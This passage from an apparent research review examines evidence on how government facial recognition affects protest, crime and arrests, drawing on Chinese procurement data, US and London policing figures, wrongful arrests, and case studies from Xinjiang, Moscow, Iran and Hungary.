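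The result needs to be replicated. After exclusions, the main comparison rested on 46 people. The researchers also say they excluded anyone with an anxiety score above 39, yet they report group averages of nearly 48. Noticing a face sooner is also very different from obeying a government. The cameras did not make participants more identifiable, since all of them had already signed a consent form.

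*The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating* describes another camera experiment, which is more closely related to conformity. People were more willing to help others when they could see a camera, but only if they had a strong need for approval and the camera could record what they did.

### Face recognition at polling stations

Researchers have rarely varied the use of face recognition itself, but *Facial Recognition Technology and Voter Turnout* (Allie, 2023) examines a case where officials did. In January 2020, the election commission in the Indian state of Telangana randomly chose 10 of the 36 polling stations in one town to verify voters' identities with face recognition. An official photographed each voter, and software compared the photo with the one on file. Voters could not switch stations, so they could avoid the check only by not voting.

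Turnout was 6.7 percentage points lower at the stations with face recognition, or about 47 fewer voters at a typical station. If the technology had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With statistical controls, the estimated difference ranged from 5.5 to 9.7 points.

Allie considers three explanations. The check took up to 30 seconds, so actual or expected queues may have put voters off. Impersonators may have stayed away, in which case some of the missing votes would have been fraudulent. Or voters may have feared surveillance, particularly Muslims, who had recently seen the government use face recognition on people protesting against a citizenship law. Turnout may have fallen more at stations with more Muslim voters, but that pattern did not hold consistently.

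This is the best evidence here on actual behavior, but it concerns verification, and officials already identified these voters by checking their photographs by eye. If fear kept voters away, they probably feared what the government could do with the technology elsewhere. A camera at a demonstration is different because it can identify people who would otherwise be anonymous.

### Activists who expect to be watched

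Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights workers. Interviewees described censoring themselves, losing contact with people who feared being associated with them, and no longer trusting their colleagues.

A Ugandan who used to speak plainly on television said, "now I have to talk in parables". A Zimbabwean activist had stopped organising large demonstrations and instead organised small ones among trusted friends. This is a serious loss for a movement that depends on numbers, even though everyone in the small group still protests.

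Several interviewees feared prison or forced disappearance, which fits the idea that people weigh the consequences they expect. But much of the mistrust came from suspected informers, and Murray and colleagues deliberately do not separate the effects of different kinds of surveillance. Their interviews therefore cannot show what face recognition adds to the effects of other surveillance.

They also cannot show how common these reactions are, because the researchers chose people who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) has a similar limit. It draws on 13 Ugandan climate activists, 11 of whom had protested against an oil pipeline and been arrested or detained. Someone too frightened ever to attend a protest would not be in that group.

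There are signs of similar effects in democracies. Murray and colleagues cite British research on anti-fracking protests where police wore cameras. One interviewee described local people who felt strongly but were too scared to take part. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance experiences of extinction rebellion activists and police*, note that little research exists on how such technology affects activists.

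People also adapt to being identifiable. Student protesters in the United States have worn masks and keffiyehs to hide from campus cameras, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*. In Zimbabwe, one well-known figure said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people who were afraid to post it themselves. A count of protesters or posts would not show either change. Adapting can keep dissent going, but it takes more effort and reduces trust and openness.

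### What people say they would accept

Opinion polls measure what people think of surveillance rather than how they respond to it. Someone can approve of police cameras and still avoid a protest because of them, or object to them and go anyway.

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, in which 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. An earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2019) covered 4,109 adults across the UK and also asked about users other than the police. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* gives the main figures from that survey.

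| Use | Response | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Police search for a suspect after a crime | 97% at least sometimes acceptable | Home Office |
| Police scan passers-by for suspects | 88% at least sometimes acceptable | Home Office |
| Officer photographs someone in the street to identify them | 84% at least sometimes acceptable | Home Office |
| Day-to-day policing, with safeguards | 49% support | Ada Lovelace Institute |
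| Public transport | 61% oppose | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Schools | 67% oppose | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Recruitment | 76% uncomfortable | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Shops tracking customers | 77% uncomfortable | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Part of the variation comes from the wording of the questions. "At least sometimes acceptable" includes people who would allow a search only after a murder, so 97% can find a use acceptable even if far fewer support the technology in general. The Home Office also described officers who had reasonable grounds or who reviewed each match, and none of its four scenarios involved a protest.

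Support for police use also varies with its purpose and with people's trust in the police. In a London survey, acceptance rose from 57% to about 83% when the question specified a search for serious offenders, according to the Greater London Authority. In the Home Office survey, support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

Americans' trust in face recognition similarly depends on who uses it. In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that 56% trusted law enforcement to use it responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 46% thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. Karpa points out in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that immigration agents now use an app to scan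 people's faces in the field, so opinion may have changed since that survey.

The newest British polls are harder to interpret. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* describes a 2026 poll for a biometric security firm in which 57% saw facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state and 54% said the innocent need not worry. At least 11% must have agreed with both statements. *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that scepticism rose 8% in a year.

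Low awareness limits any chilling effect. In the Home Office survey, only a quarter of people had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of face recognition. Of those who knew of it at all, 11% had seen or heard of it in their own area.

That may change as police use live face recognition more openly. London police first used it at a protest on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). The group had predicted that this would put many people off expressing their views. It may be right, but attendance at one march can't test the prediction, because turnout also depends on the cause, the weather and whether people expect trouble. Police could help test it by announcing cameras at some randomly chosen events, as Telangana did with its polling stations.

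### When people guard their answers

In *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel found that acceptance of face recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. Chinese respondents may really have liked the technology, which many of them used for payments and other conveniences. They may also have been careful about how they answered the survey.

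Researchers can estimate such caution with a list experiment. They give one group three harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

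Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found that support for the regime was roughly 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Questions about face recognition are probably less sensitive than questions about the regime, so people may exaggerate their support for it less. But correcting for even part of a 25-point exaggeration could bring China's apparent enthusiasm for face recognition much closer to opinion elsewhere.

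## Statistical studies: protest, crime and arrests where face recognition is in use

Public protests usually leave some record, even though people can hide their opinions from pollsters. Researchers have used records of unrest, crime and arrests to compare places with and without face recognition. Because police tend to install the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison can make an effective tool look useless or even harmful.

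### Unrest and purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether local governments in China buy face recognition because of unrest, and whether unrest then declines. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports, and counted them by quarter in each prefecture (usually a city and the surrounding countryside).

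They then searched nearly 3 million government contracts for those signed with any of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these. In one from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population. Few sources other than official identity records cover so many people, so the gallery probably did not depend on photographs from social networks.

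Security agencies bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), or about 18 incidents in a quarter, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so it took far more unrest than usual to produce one extra contract.

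Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back, which suggests that police were reacting to the unrest. They also seem to have used the software. A year after buying it, they hired fewer people, and more of the new hires went into desk jobs.

### Using weather to separate cause from coincidence

Something else could cause both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, might bring both land disputes and the tax revenue to pay for cameras. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem.

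On a day of protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one city while a similar city stays dry and has a protest. The storm is unrelated to local politics or budgets, so if the dry city then buys more face recognition, the protest is the likely reason.

The researchers took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The estimated effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

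Weather strongly predicted local unrest only when combined with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, which is not random. This weakens the method because a national wave of protest might lead cities to buy equipment for other reasons, such as orders from Beijing. The researchers controlled for anything that affected all prefectures equally in a given quarter, but some cities may respond to such orders more than others.

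The procedure also divides the data at random, and the result depends on the division. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate of 0.2, which is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. Either way, the evidence that unrest leads to purchases is fairly strong.

### Whether unrest then declined

Cities with more unrest buy more face recognition, so comparing unrest in cities with more and less of the technology would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police already had a large stock of face recognition.

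An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that it matters more whether people can be identified than whether they are filmed.

This is the most direct statistical evidence that face recognition reduces protest, but the one-quarter reduction applies only to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition had about 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter, or 6% of the average. This difference nearly vanished when the researchers added all their controls. Prefectures with more face recognition and more cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because restless places buy more of both.

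We therefore can't tell from these results how many protests the technology has prevented overall. Beraja and colleagues state that they are not claiming AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest, because a police force that invests in face recognition might also get better at keeping protests out of the news. The data would then show a decline that never happened. The researchers found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees. Their counts also roughly agree with those from other sources, such as the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. This evidence makes censorship a less likely explanation, but agreement on overall counts does not show whether reporting changed after police bought face recognition. Also, only about a quarter of the incidents were protests,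 while nearly half were threats, such as threats to boycott something.

Another possibility is that other police measures introduced at the same time explain the result. Controlling for police hiring left the estimate almost unchanged. Face recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect on unrest, so the result does not simply reflect local governments that like new technology. But the data does not cover informers, house arrests or visits to activists' families. The estimate is therefore best read as the combined effect of police investment in face recognition and whatever else the police started doing.

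The results also come from one country, where the authorities can punish people severely for protesting, so they may not apply where protest is legal and safe.

### When police footage improves commercial software

The companies that won these contracts also benefited. Two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, though the algorithm that sorted software by customer was only 72% accurate.

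Beraja and colleagues also compared these companies with others whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from an agency outside public security. The companies with security contracts still released about 10 more products. When they controlled for company size and the value of the contract, the gap fell to four products, which could have been due to chance. They reasonably point out that a contract's value is part of how it helps a company. But if money explains most of the gain, the result is weaker evidence about the reuse of face data.

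Three of the four researchers tested the role of data more directly in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A company that builds a face recognition system for the police often gets access to their video. The researchers compared companies whose first police contract came from a place with many surveillance cameras to companies whose first contract came from a place with few. The first group went on to develop substantially more commercial software.

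This is repurposing from state to market, whereas Zuboff emphasises the opposite direction. Suppose a woman walks past a police camera. A company uses the video to help train a model for the police, then uses what the model has learned in a product that recognises shoppers. She agreed to neither use, and she may never have been a customer of the company.

The researchers could not trace individual images or see what data a company received, so they used the number of cameras to estimate how much it could access. Suppliers might also learn more from police with many cameras because those police are more demanding customers. Still, this is better statistical evidence that face data flows from the state to companies than any available for the opposite direction. It also fits Lucas's picture of the state as a pioneer of surveillance better than it fits Zuboff's theory.

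### Exports and arrests of activists

Companies that won security contracts after unrest were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts. That is a large difference, since only about 1% of companies with such contracts exported. But the researchers found 176 export deals among the 7,837 companies, so the result depends on a small number of exporters.

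In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four researchers studied which countries buy surveillance AI. They counted 201 face recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such pattern for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology.

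These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but the technology did not necessarily cause it. A president who plans to weaken the courts has good reason to buy surveillance equipment first, and might have weakened them without it.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everybody reasonably content, for example by paying for public services. Surveillance helps the dictator find and arrest the most determined opponents, which reduces the need to please everyone else.

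Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Local governments spent more on security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The systems did more than face recognition, so we cannot say how much face recognition contributed. But the finding fits the idea that police reduce unrest by arresting organisers early as well as by frightening people. A count of protests can also miss some of the harm, since people who never protest may lose public services.

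### Violent crime in American cities

Police can use the same technology to find murderers. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues looked for such a benefit in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). They used data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and made use of differences in when police forces adopted face recognition.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in cities that have adopted a technology with the change in cities that have not. Suppose the murder rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000 people in a city that adopts face recognition, and from 20 to 17 in similar cities without it. The estimated effect of face recognition is then a fall of 2 per 100,000 rather than the full 5. This estimate is right only if the murder rate in the adopting city would also have fallen by 3 without face recognition.

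Johnson and colleagues found that rates of murder and other serious violence fell with the adoption of face recognition, and that racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow. If this is right, the benefit is important, because even a small percentage fall in murders across large cities would save many lives.

However, some police forces use the technology so rarely that it could hardly affect the crime rate. New Orleans police ran 13 searches in nine months and made no arrests as a result, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, which implies about 100 in 2023. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* links the drop to lawsuits over misidentifications. Other forces search much more. Researchers at Georgetown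 Law reported in 2016 that police were running about 8,000 searches a month on a system in Pinellas County, Florida. An effect on crime is more believable there, and a study that measured use by the number of searches could test whether heavy users account for any effect on crime.

Cities that adopted face recognition earlier had larger falls in violence, which is odd because the software was much worse then. This may be because they had longer to benefit. But police forces that are quick to buy one new technology probably buy others too, and those may have caused some of the fall.

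In a student thesis, Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found no link between face recognition and murder, assault or robbery, though vehicle theft fell. One pair of cities is weak evidence and doesn't refute a study of 268, but it shows how much the result can depend on which cities are compared.

### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish unusually detailed figures on live face recognition. The force made 962 arrests with it between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Met's later *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* puts the total since the force began using the technology at more than 2,100 arrests.

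Three smaller operations give context for the London total. For six months in Croydon, in south London, the Met used cameras fixed to lampposts and other structures instead of its usual vans. The British Transport Police tried live face recognition at London railway stations. Essex Police, whose area borders London, restarted its programme in April 2026 after pausing it over concerns about bias.

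| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 30 |
| Met in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 37 |
| British Transport Police, trial ending September 2026 | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Essex Police, after the April 2026 restart | 353,000 | 0 | 57 | 16 |

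The figures for the Croydon scans and false alert come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The station figures come from Carter (2026), *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. The Essex figures come from an announcement by the software's supplier, reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

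The false alert rates are very low. If each of the Met's 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at least about 99% of its alerts were correct. In the 2019 street trials, most of the people the system flagged were misidentified.

Face recognition cameras can raise few false alerts and still miss many wanted people. In a University of Cambridge test at one threshold, the Essex system correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist who walked past. The National Physical Laboratory measured 89% in its test, with one false alert per 5,700 faces. At that rate, Essex Police should have had about 62 false alerts since the restart, but it had none. The force may be using a shorter watchlist than the laboratory did, or a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more wanted people.

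In the station trial, the transport police scanned slightly more faces than the Met did in Croydon and arrested nobody, so scanning a large crowd does not by itself lead to arrests. Big Brother Watch calls the interim results laughable in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). A fairer conclusion is that the result depends heavily on who is on the watchlist and whether those people use the place.

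### What the London figures leave out

The number of arrests would be more informative if we knew how many the police would have made without face recognition. Officers might have found some of the 962 people at home the following week. In Croydon the police made 173 arrests in about 100 hours of operation, or one every 35 minutes. To judge whether that is efficient, we would need to know how many officers took part and how many wanted people they could have arrested in the same time by ordinary methods. We would also need the number of convictions, though by October 2025 the Met had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people it had arrested.

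The Met also claims that the cameras reduce crime. Crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%, according to the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. More than 60% of the people arrested had committed their offences in Croydon, so arresting them could plausibly have reduced crime there.

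But the Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate. Where crime is unusually high, it tends to fall afterwards even if nobody intervenes, because part of the peak was chance. The force had also used face recognition vans in Croydon before the pilot, so the 10.5% figure does not compare a period with face recognition to one without it. The Met gave no figure for similar town centres that had no cameras over the same months.

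Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports the Met's wider claim that face recognition contributed to London's record-low murder rate. This claim is weaker still, because murder has fallen in many cities in recent years, including ones that do not scan passers-by.

The Cambridge research in Essex, however, found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch. The group campaigns against the technology, but the researchers did not, and Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes their work as independent. A van that visits a town for a few hours may do too little to change the crime rate. Permanent cameras might do more, so the Essex result should not settle the argument about Croydon.

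### Racial differences in arrests

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. The force told the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if a quarter of the people passing the cameras were Black, and a false alert were equally likely for everyone, Black people would receive eight or more of the ten about once in 2,400 times. About half the crowd would have to be Black for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

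The software may not be the cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. The Met could help settle this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists alongside the alerts.

Correct alerts can also be unevenly spread across ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge test found the Essex system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. Suppose a system recognises 60% of wanted Black people and 45% of wanted white people. Even if everyone it flags is on the list, a wanted white person is more likely to walk past unnoticed.

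*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 US cities in 2016, matching police forces that used face recognition with similar forces that did not. Where police used it, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people.

This seems to contradict the later finding, by a team with the same lead author, that disparities did not grow. Both findings can be right, because the later study covers only arrests for violent offences. The later study also has a stronger design because it follows cities over time, whereas a single year of data cannot show whether the disparity existed before the software. False matches are unlikely to explain the 2016 result, since they would not reduce arrests of white people. Police forces with larger disparities may have been more likely to buy the technology for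 some reason that the matching did not capture.

Whom police choose to search for also matters. In New Orleans, all 15 requests that officers made were to identify Black people, in a city where somewhat more than half the population is Black. Even an accurate system would lead mainly to arrests of Black people if police used it this way.

### Wrongful arrests

According to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had counted seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States, six of them of Black people, before the documented total reached nine. Three of the known cases come from Detroit.

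Robert Williams was one of the three. In 2020 Detroit police arrested him at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a poor still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police then put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. His case was the simplest kind of repurposing, because police reused a licence photograph and did not need a technology company to supply it.

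A line-up that follows a face recognition match isn't independent evidence, because the software finds people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who then picks the same person may only be confirming the resemblance. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest people on the basis of a face recognition result alone, or of a line-up that follows directly from one. Such rules are easy to adopt and would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests.

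The count of nine is a minimum, because people arrested this way often don't know that police used face recognition, and some may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported finding 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without other evidence linking them to the crime. Police have also made many correct arrests with the technology. Nobody can calculate the error rate, because most departments do not publish how many searches they run or what the results are.

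British police have also wrongly arrested a man after a face recognition match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). With live face recognition, an officer can check the person against the picture on the spot, which may be why none of the Met's ten false alerts led to an arrest. But an investigator who finds a name in a database may not meet the suspect until the arrest.

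### What an independent trial would add

Observational studies can show that unrest came before the purchases in China, or that violence fell more in American cities with face recognition than in those without it. It is much harder to separate the effect of face recognition from the effects of other measures introduced with it. For example, a live operation in London also brings officers to a busy street, and extra officers in a high-crime area are known to reduce crime with or without cameras.

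A randomised trial could separate the effect of face recognition from that of extra officers. Police would choose, say, 60 town centres suitable for cameras, and researchers would randomly assign 20 to receive extra officers with face recognition, 20 to receive the same number of extra officers without it, and 20 to normal policing. Comparing the first two groups would show what face recognition adds. The trial should also count crime in neighbouring streets, in case offenders move there.

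The numbers needed are realistic. If each town centre has 50 relevant crimes a month, each group of 20 will have about 6,000 in six months. If crimes occurred independently, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4% between two groups. The margin would be wider because crimes come in clusters and some town centres have much more crime than others. Comparing each place with its own past would narrow it. A true fall of 10%, like the one the Met reported in Croydon, would have a good chance of being detected, but a fall of 2% would not.

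The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Two districts are too few for a trial like this, but the force could switch the cameras on in randomly chosen weeks and publish the schedule afterwards. This would probably understate the benefit, since someone arrested in a week with the cameras on commits no crimes the following week, when they are off. It would still give a good measure of how many extra arrests the cameras produce, how long officers spend on each, and how many innocent people they stop.

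Researchers outside the police should do the analysis, and should publish their plan before they see the results. Otherwise a police force that measures a dozen types of crime can report only the one that fell the most.

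## Reports from the field: how governments use face recognition on protesters, minorities and migrants

Statistics on unrest and arrests rarely include which photographs police searched or what happened to the people they found. Court judgments, leaked files and interviews are better sources for this, but they cover far fewer cases. Five of the best-known cases are from China, Russia, Iran, Hungary and the United States. They became known partly because they are alarming, so they are a poor guide to what is typical, but they can show whether a government needs faces gathered by companies to control people with face recognition.

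### Xinjiang: checkpoints and a police data platform

From late 2016 the Chinese government detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Credible estimates put the number held in camps at up to a million. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains how police decided whom to investigate. The group obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system, and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it.

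The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, petrol stations, electricity meters and officials' visits to people's homes. When it detects something unusual, it sends an officer to investigate. Someone could attract attention by using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to another person or having a relative with a new phone number. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

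At some checkpoints, the platform identifies people by their identity cards, phones or faces. It then sends officers instructions to collect information from them, hold them for questioning or arrest them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall shortly after police had released him from detention. Officers advised him to avoid public places and said the list changed every day. After another alarm, he stayed at home for weeks. This is plainly social control, but it is unclear whether his face or his identity card set off the alarms.

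The stored faces appear to be official photographs, since the app's face recognition function compares people with the photographs on their identity documents. In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It contained identity numbers, addresses and photographs for about 2.5 million people, along with places in Xinjiang where cameras had recently recorded them.

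A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform, and another company, owned by CETC at the time, built the app. CETC is the largest shareholder in Hikvision, the camera maker. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance equipment, reported in 2018 that Hikvision had won a contract that included face recognition cameras at 967 mosques in one Xinjiang county.

The role of Megvii, one of the two suppliers Zuboff mentions, is less certain. Human Rights Watch originally reported that the police app used Megvii's technology, then found that the code was inoperable and corrected its report. *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019) had repeated the claim and added the correction. Other evidence links Megvii to surveillance of Uyghurs. IPVM found a 2018 report in which the telecoms company Huawei recorded that Megvii's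 software had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm". Such an alarm would use face analysis to sort people by ethnicity, but a successful test does not show that police in Xinjiang used it.

The best evidence on punishment comes from the China Cables, classified Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. In one week of June 2017, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to camps and jailed another 706. The figures do not show how many of these people had been recognised by cameras.

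Human Rights Watch found no formal way for people to learn what data the platform held about them or to challenge it, and considers much of the surveillance illegal even under Chinese law. Its evidence is strong on what officials were told to do but weaker on how often they did it, because the researchers could not log in to the central system. The app it describes dates from November 2017.

Of the five cases, Xinjiang most resembles Zuboff's account of behaviour being turned into forecasts. But the forecasts were crude. Many apparently followed simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. They also led to detention in camps, whereas Zuboff defines instrumentarian power as working without terror.

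### Moscow: a cardboard figure on the metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. They arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for not telling the authorities in advance about a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

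In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant, Glukhin, told the European Court of Human Rights that police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from screenshots of a Telegram channel and then to find him with live cameras. He couldn't prove it because Russian law did not require police to record such searches. The court accepted his account because the Russian government had not clearly denied it and the judges saw no other explanation for how quickly police had identified him. That inference is sensible, though a search log would have been better evidence.

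The court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. His protest was peaceful and endangered nobody, so using such intrusive technology against him met no "pressing social need". The judges said that identifying and arresting peaceful protesters this way could have a chilling effect. They required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, and even stronger safeguards for its live use.

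The ruling leaves governments some room to use face recognition. Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court treated the technology as highly intrusive but not as inherently incompatible with human rights. A country with detailed rules and a more serious reason for the search might win a similar case. The judgment probably had little effect in Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

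Glukhin's case was one of many. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police also used the cameras to detain people on their way to demonstrations. These detentions are stronger evidence of control than fewer protests would be, because the individuals whom police stopped can be identified.

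More than 3,000 Moscow cameras had live face recognition by September 2017, according to the European Court of Human Rights, and the metro added it in 2018. One supplier was NtechLab, a Moscow start-up whose history supports Zuboff's argument better than anything else in these five cases. In 2015 it did well in the MegaFace competition, which used photographs from Flickr. The next year it released FindFace, an app that let anyone photograph a stranger and search for the same face on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. In 2018 it closed the public app to concentrate on businesses and governments.

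NtechLab became known for its use of photographs from social networks before its software helped police find protesters. But this does not show that Moscow's version was trained on those photographs, or that police searched VKontakte profiles. The Russian police already have passport photographs of nearly every adult, which would make a better gallery to search. Social media did supply the picture that started the search for Glukhin.

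### Iran: headscarves, cameras and number plates

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In 2022 an official responsible for enforcing public morals announced a plan to identify women with uncovered hair by comparing camera images with the national identity database. In April 2023 the police said they would use cameras in public places to find these women.

The main international source on Iran's use of surveillance to enforce its hijab rules is the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on the country. Its March 2025 report described drones used to look for women without a hijab in Tehran and southern Iran, and face recognition software reportedly installed at the entrance of Tehran's Amirkabir University in 2024. It also described an app called Nazer, which lets police and approved members of the public report a woman without a hijab in a vehicle by entering the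 number plate, place and time. The car's owner then receives a text message, and police can impound the car if the offence is repeated.

According to police figures quoted by Amnesty International, officers sent almost a million warnings by text message between mid-April and mid-June 2023, ordered people to stop using their cars in 133,174 cases and confiscated 2,000 cars. They also referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. A stricter law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect in December 2024, but the government suspended it.

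Only part of this system needs face recognition. A number plate identifies the car's registered owner, who may be the woman's husband or father, so the warning can be sent without analysing her face. Some women reported receiving penalties without meeting a police officer. This is consistent with face recognition, but a neighbour's report or a number plate could explain some of those cases.

The evidence on suppliers is also thin. IPVM reported that the Chinese company Tiandy had sold cameras to Iranian security forces, but this doesn't show that Tiandy supplied the software used to identify women by their faces. Iran did not let the UN mission into the country, so the investigators relied on interviews, documents and public statements. These sources show convincingly that the state used cameras and phones to punish women. How much face recognition contributed is still uncertain. Iranian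 officials have good reason to exaggerate its role, because a woman who believes the cameras can identify her may cover her hair even if they can't.

### Hungary: a law against marchers that police did not enforce

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, a rule aimed at the annual Budapest Pride march. The legislation made attending them a petty offence, with a fine of up to €500. It also allowed police to use face recognition for every petty offence, when previously they could use it only for those that carried a custodial sentence. Parliament passed the package within 24 hours.

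*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes how police search for a face. Hungary's forensic institute stores face templates computed from identity cards, passports, driving licences, and some criminal and asylum records. For a petty offence, police submit a still image, perhaps from their own video of a demonstration. The system automatically returns codes for the five closest matches. Police then choose the most likely match and request that person's photograph.

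In criminal cases, by contrast, two experts must independently agree on a match. The weaker check for petty offences matters because the system returns five candidates even for a foreign visitor, who is unlikely to be in the archive. Police told the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union that they collected no statistics on wrong identifications. The authorities also refused to name the brand of the software or give its accuracy, according to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote for a UN expert on freedom of assembly.

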